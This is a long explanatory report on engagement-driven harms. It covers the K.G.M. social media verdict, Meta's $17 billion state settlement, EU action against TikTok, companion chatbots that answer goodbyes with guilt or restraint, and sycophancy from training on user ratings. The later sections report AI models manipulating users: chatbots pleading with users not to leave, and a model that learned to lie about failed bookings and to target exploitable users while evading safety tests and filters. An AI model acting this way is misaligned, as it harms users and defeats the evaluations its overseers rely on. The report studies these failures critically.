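| Both | $3 million | $3 million | $6 million |

The companies can easily afford $6 million, but they had reason to fight a single case hard because 2,000 awards of that size would total $12 billion.

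The findings on design and on warnings also point to different remedies. A warning gives children or parents information they lacked, and might persuade some of them to stay off the app. It does much less for a girl who already knows she scrolls too much and can't stop, and helping her would require changing the app itself.

### How a design claim avoids Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. If a user libels someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Meta. The law has also stopped many suits over users' harmful videos and posts, because a platform could have prevented the harm only by removing or hiding them.

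A claim about design relies on a different duty. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. Snap could have removed the filter without changing anyone's posts, so the parents were suing it as a product maker, not as a publisher. Kaley's lawyers made a similar argument about infinite scroll and autoplay.

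Before the trial, Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025) that Meta was not immune merely because content was one of the causes of K.G.M.'s injury. Meta could argue that content caused the harm, since without users' posts there would have been no compulsive use and no injury. Kuhl rejected that reasoning, as K.G.M. had evidence that features drawing her into compulsive viewing were a substantial factor. She wrote that Meta was still free to tell the jury that content had injured K.G.M.

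An invented example shows why she separated the two. Suppose a teenager watches dull posts for 5 minutes, however the app delivers them. The teenager watches gripping posts for 60 minutes if each new page requires pressing a button, and for 100 minutes if the feed never ends. The content is a necessary cause of 95 of those 100 minutes, because without gripping posts the teenager would have stopped after 5. But the endless feed added 40 minutes, which the company could remove by bringing back the button, without taking down any posts.

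This argument works well for infinite scroll, autoplay, the timing of notifications, and beauty filters, which the company makes itself. It is harder to apply to recommendations, because choosing what to show is close to what a newspaper editor does. A rule that a feed must pause after twenty posts applies equally to recipes and diet videos, but a rule against recommending diet videos to a girl who lingers over them depends on what the videos contain.

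Kuhl told the jurors not to hold the companies responsible for content, but the verdict forms have no separate answer for each feature. If a higher court decided that the law protects recommendations, it could not tell from the forms whether the jurors had relied on recommendations to reach their verdicts.

AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling* argues that the plaintiff's lawyers dodged both Section 230 and the First Amendment by treating Instagram and YouTube as defective goods when they are services that convey protected speech. The objection has some force, because almost any complaint about content can be reworded as a complaint about the software that delivered it, and companies afraid of damages might remove lawful posts. Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* argues that lawmakers can regulate design and still protect speech. That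 seems right for a feature like autoplay, which a company can switch off regardless of what is playing, but it is less clear for a system that learns which subjects hold a particular child's attention.

### The refusal to overturn the verdict

Meta and Google asked Kuhl to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, but she refused on 9 June 2026. According to Insurance Journal (2026), she held that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices and noted that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding that Kaley's harms "flowed directly" from YouTube's design. She found substantial evidence that the platform's features could maximise engagement "to the point of creating addiction", whatever the videos were about.

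Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and Google had said it would appeal too. An appeal court normally defers to a jury on facts, such as the cause of Kaley's depression, but decides questions of law for itself. The companies therefore have a better chance with arguments based on Section 230 and the First Amendment. A published appeal ruling in their favour would bind trial courts across California and could end many of the other suits there, though federal courts could still interpret Section 230 differently.

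### New Mexico and the states' settlement

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and failing to protect young users from sexual predators. That case depended less on how compelling the apps were. Section 230 is less of an obstacle to a claim that a company's safety assurances were false, because those assurances are the company's own speech. In a second phase of the case, due to begin in May, the state is asking a judge to order age checks, the removal of predators and an end to encrypted messages for minors.

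A larger case began on 18 August in a federal court in Oakland. States accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use by children, hiding the risks and collecting data on children under 13 without parental consent. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company put profit ahead of safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had started to defend its record when the parties settled on 26 August. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

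Meta's settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the changes for users under 18.

| Feature | New rule | Exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours | Only a parent can lift it; falls to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms |
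| Night use | Blocked from midnight to 6am | Only a parent can lift it; extends to 10pm–7am if other platforms accept similar terms |
| Notifications | Blocked from 10pm to 7am and during school hours | A default setting |
| Numbers of likes and reactions | Hidden | None listed |
| Filters imitating cosmetic procedures | Banned | None listed |
| Feed without personalisation | Available | The teenager has to choose it |

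The two-hour limit applies to Facebook and Instagram combined, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). It doesn't help a teenager who spends 90 unhappy minutes a day on them, and one who reaches the limit can switch to TikTok. The lower limit that applies if rivals join is meant to address this switching.

The limits cover every teenager at once, so they partly address the collective trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe. A student has much less to miss if the app also locks her friends out at midnight, provided that most parents leave the default in place.

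The feed option looks weaker, because most of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' study had kept the default feed, and teenagers may be no more willing to change their settings. California's summary also lists no ban on infinite scroll or autoplay, two of the features Kaley blamed. The deal does require pauses in use (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*), but these will help less if teenagers can easily dismiss them.

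An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance. California says the auditor will have broad access to Meta's information, report regularly and be able to take concerns to the attorneys general. This is a stronger check than the one in the Amazon order, under which Amazon keeps copies of its screens for the FTC. The auditor will also need to examine Meta's age checks, because the limits don't apply to a 14-year-old whose account lists her age as 19. Meta must also answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, which is easier to verify than the quality of its answers.

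Reports of the settlement amount vary because part of it is conditional. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* gives a maximum of $17.1 billion and a minimum of $12.1 billion, and PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok. The maximum, payable over ten years, equals about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta's share of Kaley's award equals about eleven minutes of that revenue. Meta said it had worked with the states "to set a new industry standard" and urged its rivals to adopt similar measures.

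Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, bringing the total to roughly $18 billion. New Mexico and Florida are not among the 47 states. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the offer a "weak payoff attempt" and promised a trial, according to Orlando Weekly. The settlement also does not resolve personal-injury suits like Kaley's or the suits brought by school districts. Snap paid to settle Kaley's case alone, and several states have sued it separately.

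### State laws on feeds for minors

State legislatures have tried to get similar changes through legislation. California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act of 2024 bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Such a feed selects or orders users' posts based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device. Minors can still see posts from accounts they follow in chronological order. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also from 2024, takes much the same approach. Virginia instead set a default limit of one hour a day on each app for users under 16.

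Florida's law goes further by barring children under 14 from having accounts on certain platforms and requiring a parent's consent for 14- and 15-year-olds. It identifies those platforms partly by features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. The law is still before the courts, although judges lifted a preliminary injunction against it in 2025.

NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, has challenged many of these laws under the First Amendment. It argues that choosing and ordering posts in a feed is expression, much as choosing articles is for a newspaper. The Supreme Court accepted much of this argument in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state limits on removing posts. It said that a platform that puts together a feed according to its own content standards is generally engaged in protected speech. But the majority expressly left open the question of feeds whose algorithms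 respond only to how users behave online, which are the main target of the California and New York laws.

A platform could reply that its ranking reflects both users' behaviour and its own view of what makes a good post, as X's weights for replies and reports do. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block California's feed restriction as a whole, because whether a feed is expressive depends on how each company's algorithm works. It did block a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. A lower court had already blocked the Act's limits on notifications at night and during school hours.

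Less than a year later, Meta agreed in its settlement with the states to hide like counts from minors and to silence notifications at night and during school hours. A company can accept restrictions that a legislature might not be able to impose, which gives states a reason to sue even where courts may strike down their statutes. Meta and the states negotiated these restrictions privately, with Meta under the threat of a huge penalty. Meta had said in a court filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts thought very unlikely. Meta's competitors took no part in the negotiations and don't have to follow the terms.

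### The European route

The European Union's Digital Services Act places duties on large platforms whether or not an injured user sues. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, and again before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing, and the assessment must cover the design of recommender systems. The company must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce the risks it finds. Independent auditors check its work once a year, and the European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

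An early case under this duty concerned TikTok Lite, an app that TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024. It gave users points for watching videos, and they could exchange the points for rewards such as gift cards. The Commission opened proceedings within weeks, objecting that TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction before the launch. By August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards scheme from the EU, without the Commission having to show that the points had made anyone ill.

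In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its main app's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations could harm users, including minors. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also thought TikTok's safeguards were weak, because users could easily dismiss the screen-time reminders and parents needed time and skill to set up the controls.

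The Commission wanted TikTok to phase out features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and change its recommender system. These demands would change the product more than most of Meta's settlement with the states does, and they would also protect adults. TikTok called the Commission's description of its platform false and said it would contest the findings. The Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta in July. Proposals for a separate EU law, the Digital Fairness Act, include off switches for addictive features.

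"Preliminary" means that the Commission has set out its case but not decided it. The company can examine the file, reply in writing and offer commitments, as TikTok did over its rewards scheme. The Commission can impose a fine only with a final decision, which the company can challenge in the EU's courts. It fined X €120 million under other parts of the Act in December 2025, partly for X's misleading blue "verified" ticks, about seventeen months after issuing preliminary findings in July 2024. At that pace, TikTok would get a decision on the February findings in mid-2027.

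### One person's injury and a million small ones

Kaley had to show that specific companies had harmed her, against a defence that used her family history and medical records. The Commission instead has to show that a company did not look properly for a risk or did too little about it. This difference matters most for harms that are small for each person but common across a population.

Suppose 10% of a platform's 100 million users would sleep badly without autoplay, and 11% sleep badly with it. Autoplay is then the cause for one million of the 11 million users who sleep badly. Any one of the 11 million who sued would probably lose because, based on the statistics alone, there is about a 91% chance that something else caused her poor sleep. A regulator looking at the whole population could still reasonably tell the company to change the feature.

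This advantage depends on measuring the rise from 10% to 11%, which is difficult when the experimental evidence on social media use and wellbeing is mixed. The company is best placed to run the test but has little wish to find the extra million. The Act gives it a reason to try, because failing to examine a serious risk can be a breach. But a company might also respond by writing long, careful reports while changing very little in the app, and auditors may find it easier to check that an assessment exists than to check that it addresses the right questions.

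Litigation has other strengths. Kaley's case put Meta's internal documents in front of a jury and the public, and it won her money, which a European fine would not have done. But the verdict came late, when she was 20, fourteen years after she first opened YouTube.

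## How companion chatbots respond when users try to leave

Unlike an endless feed, a conversation has an obvious stopping place, because people often say goodbye. Users of companion chatbots, which are sold as friends, partners or confidants, therefore often say clearly that they want to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how popular apps respond to these goodbyes.

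The researchers first checked how often people say goodbye to chatbots. A farewell appeared in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer ones. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and the rate passed 50% in some of the longest, so users who say goodbye tend to be the most absorbed.

### Six apps and 1,200 goodbyes

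For the audit, GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, played the user on six widely downloaded apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot. The researchers then sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. The paper's abstract overstates the realism of this setup by calling these "real farewells", since the apps and their replies were real but no person was trying to leave.

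Two of the paper's authors read the replies and judged 59% of them manipulative at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.ai, 13.5% at Chai and none at Flourish. The paper's average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the figure to 31%.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
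| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going", after the chatbot describes grabbing the user's arm | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on with the earlier topic | 3% |

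The shares add up to 107%, presumably because some replies combined tactics. The most common tactic is also the mildest, and a friend might say "You're leaving already?" out of politeness. Excluding those replies, about a quarter of the goodbyes on the first five apps still drew a stronger tactic. The chatbots sent these replies after only four exchanges, too early for any relationship that a goodbye could hurt.

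### How much longer people stayed

To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell and got one of six randomly assigned replies, either a friendly goodbye or one of five tactics from the audit. They could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they would want to quit it and how likely they were to speak badly of it. The table shows the average results from both experiments.

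| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Wish to quit | Bad word of mouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| "One more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressing for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
| "I need you" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

The paper's headline claim is that manipulative farewells raise engagement "by up to 14×". That figure measures the number of messages sent, and it is so large partly because people who got an ordinary goodbye sent almost none. The most effective reply kept people in the conversation for an extra 82 seconds. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so many may not have particularly wanted to leave. The experiment is good evidence that the wording of a farewell changes what people do next, but weaker evidence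 that it overrides a real decision to leave.

Questionnaire answers suggested that curiosity kept people in the chat after "one more thing". Anger helped explain why people wrote more messages and words after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer. That would fit people sending a quick rebuke and leaving. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effects. A third experiment, with 1,160 people, compared "one more thing" with an ordinary goodbye after chats of 5 or 15 minutes. The tactic worked equally well after both. In the longer chats, it raised curiosity from 52 to 68 out of 100, while enjoyment stayed at about 57.

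Politeness may keep people talking as much as curiosity or anger does. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. Users answered courteously in 43% of them and repeated that they were leaving in 75%. One participant reassured Jessie and added, "You take care of yourself too". But the questionnaire had no questions about politeness, so the researchers could not compare it with the other motives.

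### What it costs the company

Guilt seems to serve the company poorly. "I need you" gained the least extra time of the five tactics, and it made people much more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. Restraint kept people longer than guilt did but put them off even more. "One more thing" is the most worrying of the five because it gained the most time without measurably harming the company's reputation.

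De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are "not very good at detecting" this kind of manipulation. In his own data, however, readers did rate "one more thing" as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but this didn't make them want to leave the app. A later summary of the research, Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), adds that curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they perceive manipulative intent. Teaching users to recognize the manipulation might therefore help, although they would still have to resist it themselves.

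### Did the companies choose this?

Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. It gave no manipulative replies in 200 attempts to leave, so its true rate of manipulative replies is probably below 1.5%. The researchers conclude that manipulative design is not inevitable.

The other five companies may not have designed their replies to manipulate. A language model trained on romantic fiction may imitate a pleading lover without anyone asking it to, and training on users' ratings could encourage this. On Character.ai, users create the characters, and some may have written a jealous boyfriend on purpose. User-written characters can't be the whole explanation, because Replika presents a single companion of its own and still had a rate of 31%. De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know how the behaviour arises or whether designers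 know how common it is.

If the experiments carry over to real apps, a company that had carefully tested its chatbot's farewells would have dropped "I need you" and used "one more thing" everywhere. Yet the needy replies were more common in the audit. This suggests that companies had not deliberately tuned many of the replies, and that the apps could become better at keeping people in conversation if companies began to test them. Any company can now check its own product with a few hundred scripted goodbyes. On Klenk's view that careless influence can be manipulative, a company that leaves the pleading in place after such a check has chosen to do so.

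### Relationships that last months

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions when they were 18 to 25, and collected chat excerpts from 13 of them. One woman, about to delete her app, said the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". When a man told his companion that he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A possessive character threatened suicide when another woman tried to end their relationship. Another user had based that character on a mentally ill figure from a book.

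Chen and Hiniker call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning interfaces that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to look after a relationship. They recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their experiences, so the interviews can't show how common these events are. But the interviews do suggest that guilt may work better on people who have been attached to a chatbot for months than it did on strangers in an experiment.

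Companion chatbots can also benefit users. An earlier study by De Freitas and other colleagues found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness, largely because users felt heard. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat daily with a companion or play word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming, which is evidence against the idea that companions are inherently addictive.

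Longer studies are less reassuring, though none is conclusive. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week randomised study, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who used the chatbot more each day were more emotionally dependent on it, but their dependence may have led to the heavier use. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) followed two groups of users. One group reported an 18% rise in withdrawal-related dependence. The other reported a similar rise in the sense of failing to cut down, but the first group did not, so that result could be due to chance.

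*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest of these studies, followed Character.AI users for an average of 12 months, surveying 1,182 people at the start and 439 of them again at the end. Users who stayed heavily engaged had lower wellbeing, and spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of the link. A user one standard deviation above average in intensity of use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation less of that time went with wellbeing about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplied together, these figures give a small loss of wellbeing through reduced time with people, roughly 0.02 standard deviations.

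It is also unclear what causes what, because the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time. Someone who becomes unhappy may see fewer friends and turn to a chatbot for company. Leaving was possible, since 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI. Those who had started using it mainly for companionship were no more likely than others to still be using it.

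The evidence on loneliness is a good reason not to ban companion chatbots, but it does little to justify manipulative goodbyes. If users benefit from feeling heard, a chatbot can provide that and still let them leave when they want to. Nobody has shown that pleading with them to stay adds to the benefit, and lonely users may find such pleas harder to ignore than most users do.

### Which rules reach a goodbye

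Lawmakers in nearly every US state have introduced chatbot bills in the past two years, and Karpas reports that most of these bills focus on telling users that they are talking to software. Such notices would do little about how chatbots respond when users say goodbye, because the participants in the experiments knew that Jessie was an AI and many were polite to it anyway.

| Measure | Would it cover a manipulative goodbye to an adult? | Enforcement |
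|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 (2025) | No. It covers disclosure, self-harm and minors | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York's companion law (2025) | No. It covers disclosure and self-harm | State attorney general |
| Italy's fine on Replika (2025) | No. It concerned personal data and age checks | €5 million fine |
| FTC inquiry (2025) | Not by itself, because it is a study | None yet |
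| California's SB 1119 (2026) | Only if the company hasn't determined the user's age | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm or their parents |
| New York's ban on unsafe features (2026) | Only if the company hasn't checked the user's age | State attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |

An early version of California's SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", for adults as well as minors, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The enacted text, published by LegiScan as *Companion chatbots* (2025), omits that clause. The law instead requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled. For known minors, it also requires a reminder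 every three hours to take a break. New York's 2025 law similarly requires companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services and to remind all users at least once a day that the companion isn't human, according to the New York State Senate's summary.

Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, for processing personal data without a valid legal basis, giving users inadequate privacy information and failing to check their ages. A company could correct all three failings and its chatbot could still beg users to stay. The FTC's inquiry is more relevant to this problem because the agency asked seven companies how they make money from engagement, as well as how they protect children. Georgetown Law describes the inquiry as a study, and it doesn't itself prohibit any practice, though the companies' answers could lead to enforcement.

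### Two laws that deal with leaving

The two 2026 state laws go further. California's (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging a child from taking breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often. By default, it also limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turns off push notifications. Companies must undergo independent audits, and the main duties begin in July 2027. OpenAI supported the law, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

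A New York law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lists twelve unsafe chatbot features, including "emotional appeals", flattery, and any suggestion that the chatbot has human emotions or a personal relationship with the user. The sponsor's memo described chatbots that simulate sadness and instil guilt so that young users stay longer, according to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026).

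New York's list clearly covers the reply "I need you." It may not cover "Before you go, I want to say one more thing," which expresses no obvious emotion and claims no relationship. California's clause on breaks fits that reply better, because the clause concerns a reply's effect on someone who is trying to stop. New York's wording therefore covers the tactics that users already dislike more reliably than the tactic that kept them chatting longest.

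Both laws incidentally give adults some protection. In California, a company that doesn't determine users' ages must treat everyone as a child for most purposes. In New York, the ban applies until the company has used an approved method to establish that the user is an adult, and ticking an "over 18" box isn't enough. Once users have proved they are adults, however, the app may plead with them to stay, even if they are lonely. This gap is what one would expect from Xu and colleagues' criticism of protecting only listed groups.

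Critics of New York's law say it covers too much. CCIA (2026), a trade group for technology companies, said that the bill's vague terms could eliminate tutoring tools that adapt to a pupil and push minors towards unregulated foreign apps. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, asked where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends" and banned behaviour begins (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Brinsa relays the group's example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy one day and asks about a chocolate bar the next. The law's limits on memory may stop the chatbot from using what it knows to warn her. The legislature could fix this by amending the memory clause without changing the ban on emotional appeals.

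Levy also reports that Congress has done little. For adults whose age a company has checked, that mostly leaves general consumer law, such as the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices. That law fits poorly because a user who knows she is talking to software is not obviously deceived by "I need you", and 82 seconds is a small injury unless a regulator adds it up over millions of users. The case would be easier if the reply led to a sale, for instance if a chatbot offered a departing user a selfie and the app charged her to see it. In Europe, the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability could also apply to adults, but only under strict conditions.

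The clause California dropped might have stopped a language-tutoring chatbot from suggesting another lesson tomorrow. A rule for adults could be much narrower. It could bar a chatbot from pleading, asking a question or offering something new once a user has said goodbye. Regulators could test compliance with scripted farewells, as De Freitas and colleagues did, and users could still chat for as long as they liked. The rule would need an exception for a goodbye that sounds like a suicide threat, because the chatbot should then try to keep the person talking and direct them to help.

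## Chat assistants trained on user approval

A general-purpose assistant has less reason than a companion chatbot to beg users to stay, but training can still teach it to tell them what they want to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing the update four days later.

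### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI refines its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape how the model replies, much as X's weights shape its feed.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They included better use of user feedback, fresher data and changes to memory, the feature that carries information about a user between chats. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It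 also believes that the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

In a hypothetical example, a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 on user approval.

| Weight on user approval | Candid reply's score | Flattering reply's score |
|---|---|---|
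| 20% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Somewhere past 40%, training starts to favour flattery, even though nobody has asked for it and the main signal still rewards candour. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish its weights or a separate test of each change, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

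### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI's standard tests of the new model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, even though its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

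The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured thumbs ratings, preferences and usage, which were much the same as what the new training signal rewarded. Amazon's tests had a similar flaw when they counted people who had joined Prime by accident as successes.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. These commitments don't include ending the use of thumbs ratings as a training signal. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

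### How approval can reward manipulation

A thumbs-up shows that someone liked a reply when they read it. It doesn't show why, or whether they would still like it a week later. Training on such ratings goes through the same few steps over and over:

1. The model's replies vary somewhat at random.
2. Users approve of some replies more than others.
3. Training makes replies like those more common, whatever won the approval.
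4. The new model talks to users, and their ratings train the next version.

A user who can't see that a flight booking has failed may give a thumbs-up to a false confirmation, but would have given a thumbs-down if the assistant had reported the failure. Training the assistant on these ratings then rewards it for lying.

The ratings can also reward a model for treating users differently. Suppose 98 users in 100 approve of sound advice 70% of the time and of encouragement to drink 30% of the time, while for the other two these rates are reversed. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets approval 69.2% of the time, and one that encourages everyone to drink gets it 30.8% of the time. A model that can identify the second group and encourages only them to drink gets 70%. The gain is only 0.8 percentage points, but training that maximises approval will reinforce this behaviour if it arises.

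Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a real model can learn to manipulate users when it is trained on their feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only single replies marked good or bad, which thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings provide. Nobody instructed the model to manipulate anyone, whereas Google DeepMind gave such instructions in its experiments on manipulation.

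When every simulated user gave exploitable ratings, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model told users that failed bookings had succeeded, agreed with extreme political opinions, and left out the drawbacks of harmful choices users were considering.

The researchers then set up a therapy-like setting in which most users responded well to sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement of harmful habits. Each user had a short background description. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It did this even when the descriptions did not call those users gullible. In one pair of almost identical conversations, changing the user's described character was enough to reverse the advice.

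### Why average scores and safeguards failed

If a model harms only the exploitable 2% of its users, its overall harm rate is at most 2%, and a standard test without the cues that trigger the harmful behavior may detect no harm. The model trained with 2% exploitable users scored about the same as the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful advice, but it improved the model's safety scores, so a developer could easily have concluded that it had worked.

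The second used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. It often helped, but it backfired in the booking task. The filter removed conversations that falsely claimed a booking had gone through, so the model being trained learned instead to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to go to New York in such weather. Users may never suspect this tactic, whereas they would discover a false booking when they found they had no seat on the plane.

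The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so reading it quickly would also be a poor safeguard.

It is uncertain how far this applies to real assistants, because the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, the models were small, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was too unstable to show whether longer conversations make the problem worse. However, the same pattern appeared in larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family. The experiment also suggests that training on user ratings is riskier than training on paid reviewers' ratings, because a model normally has no information about the reviewer and can't tailor its tactics to them.

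Memory gives an assistant more information about a user. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) finds that memory can also cause the opposite failure, in which an assistant gives too much weight to a user's past and overrides what she is asking for now. In an experiment with 360 people, when the assistant drafted a suspension letter instead of a cancellation letter, 75% of participants sent it. Eleven of them still said they wanted to cancel. Making an assistant less agreeable is therefore not enough to protect a user's agency if the assistant then substitutes its own idea of what she wants.

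### Advice that takes the user's side

Flattery matters most when someone asks whether they have behaved badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, put such questions to 11 language models. The questions included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be at fault, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of the posts.

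Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that, in the version of the study published in *Science* in March 2026, models endorsed users 49% more than people did. This is probably a gap in percentage points, because the Reddit posts were selected so that the human rate was zero, and no rate can be 49% more than zero. In the 2025 version, people endorsed the user in 39% of general advice questions, and the models' rate was 47 points higher.

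Those rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done. For general advice, a typical model gave a clear verdict in 885 of 3,027 replies. If 40 replies in 100 approve, 10 disapprove and 50 do neither, the endorsement rate is 80%, although 60 of the replies didn't endorse anything. Cheng and colleagues report that, under other ways of counting, models still endorsed users far more than people did.

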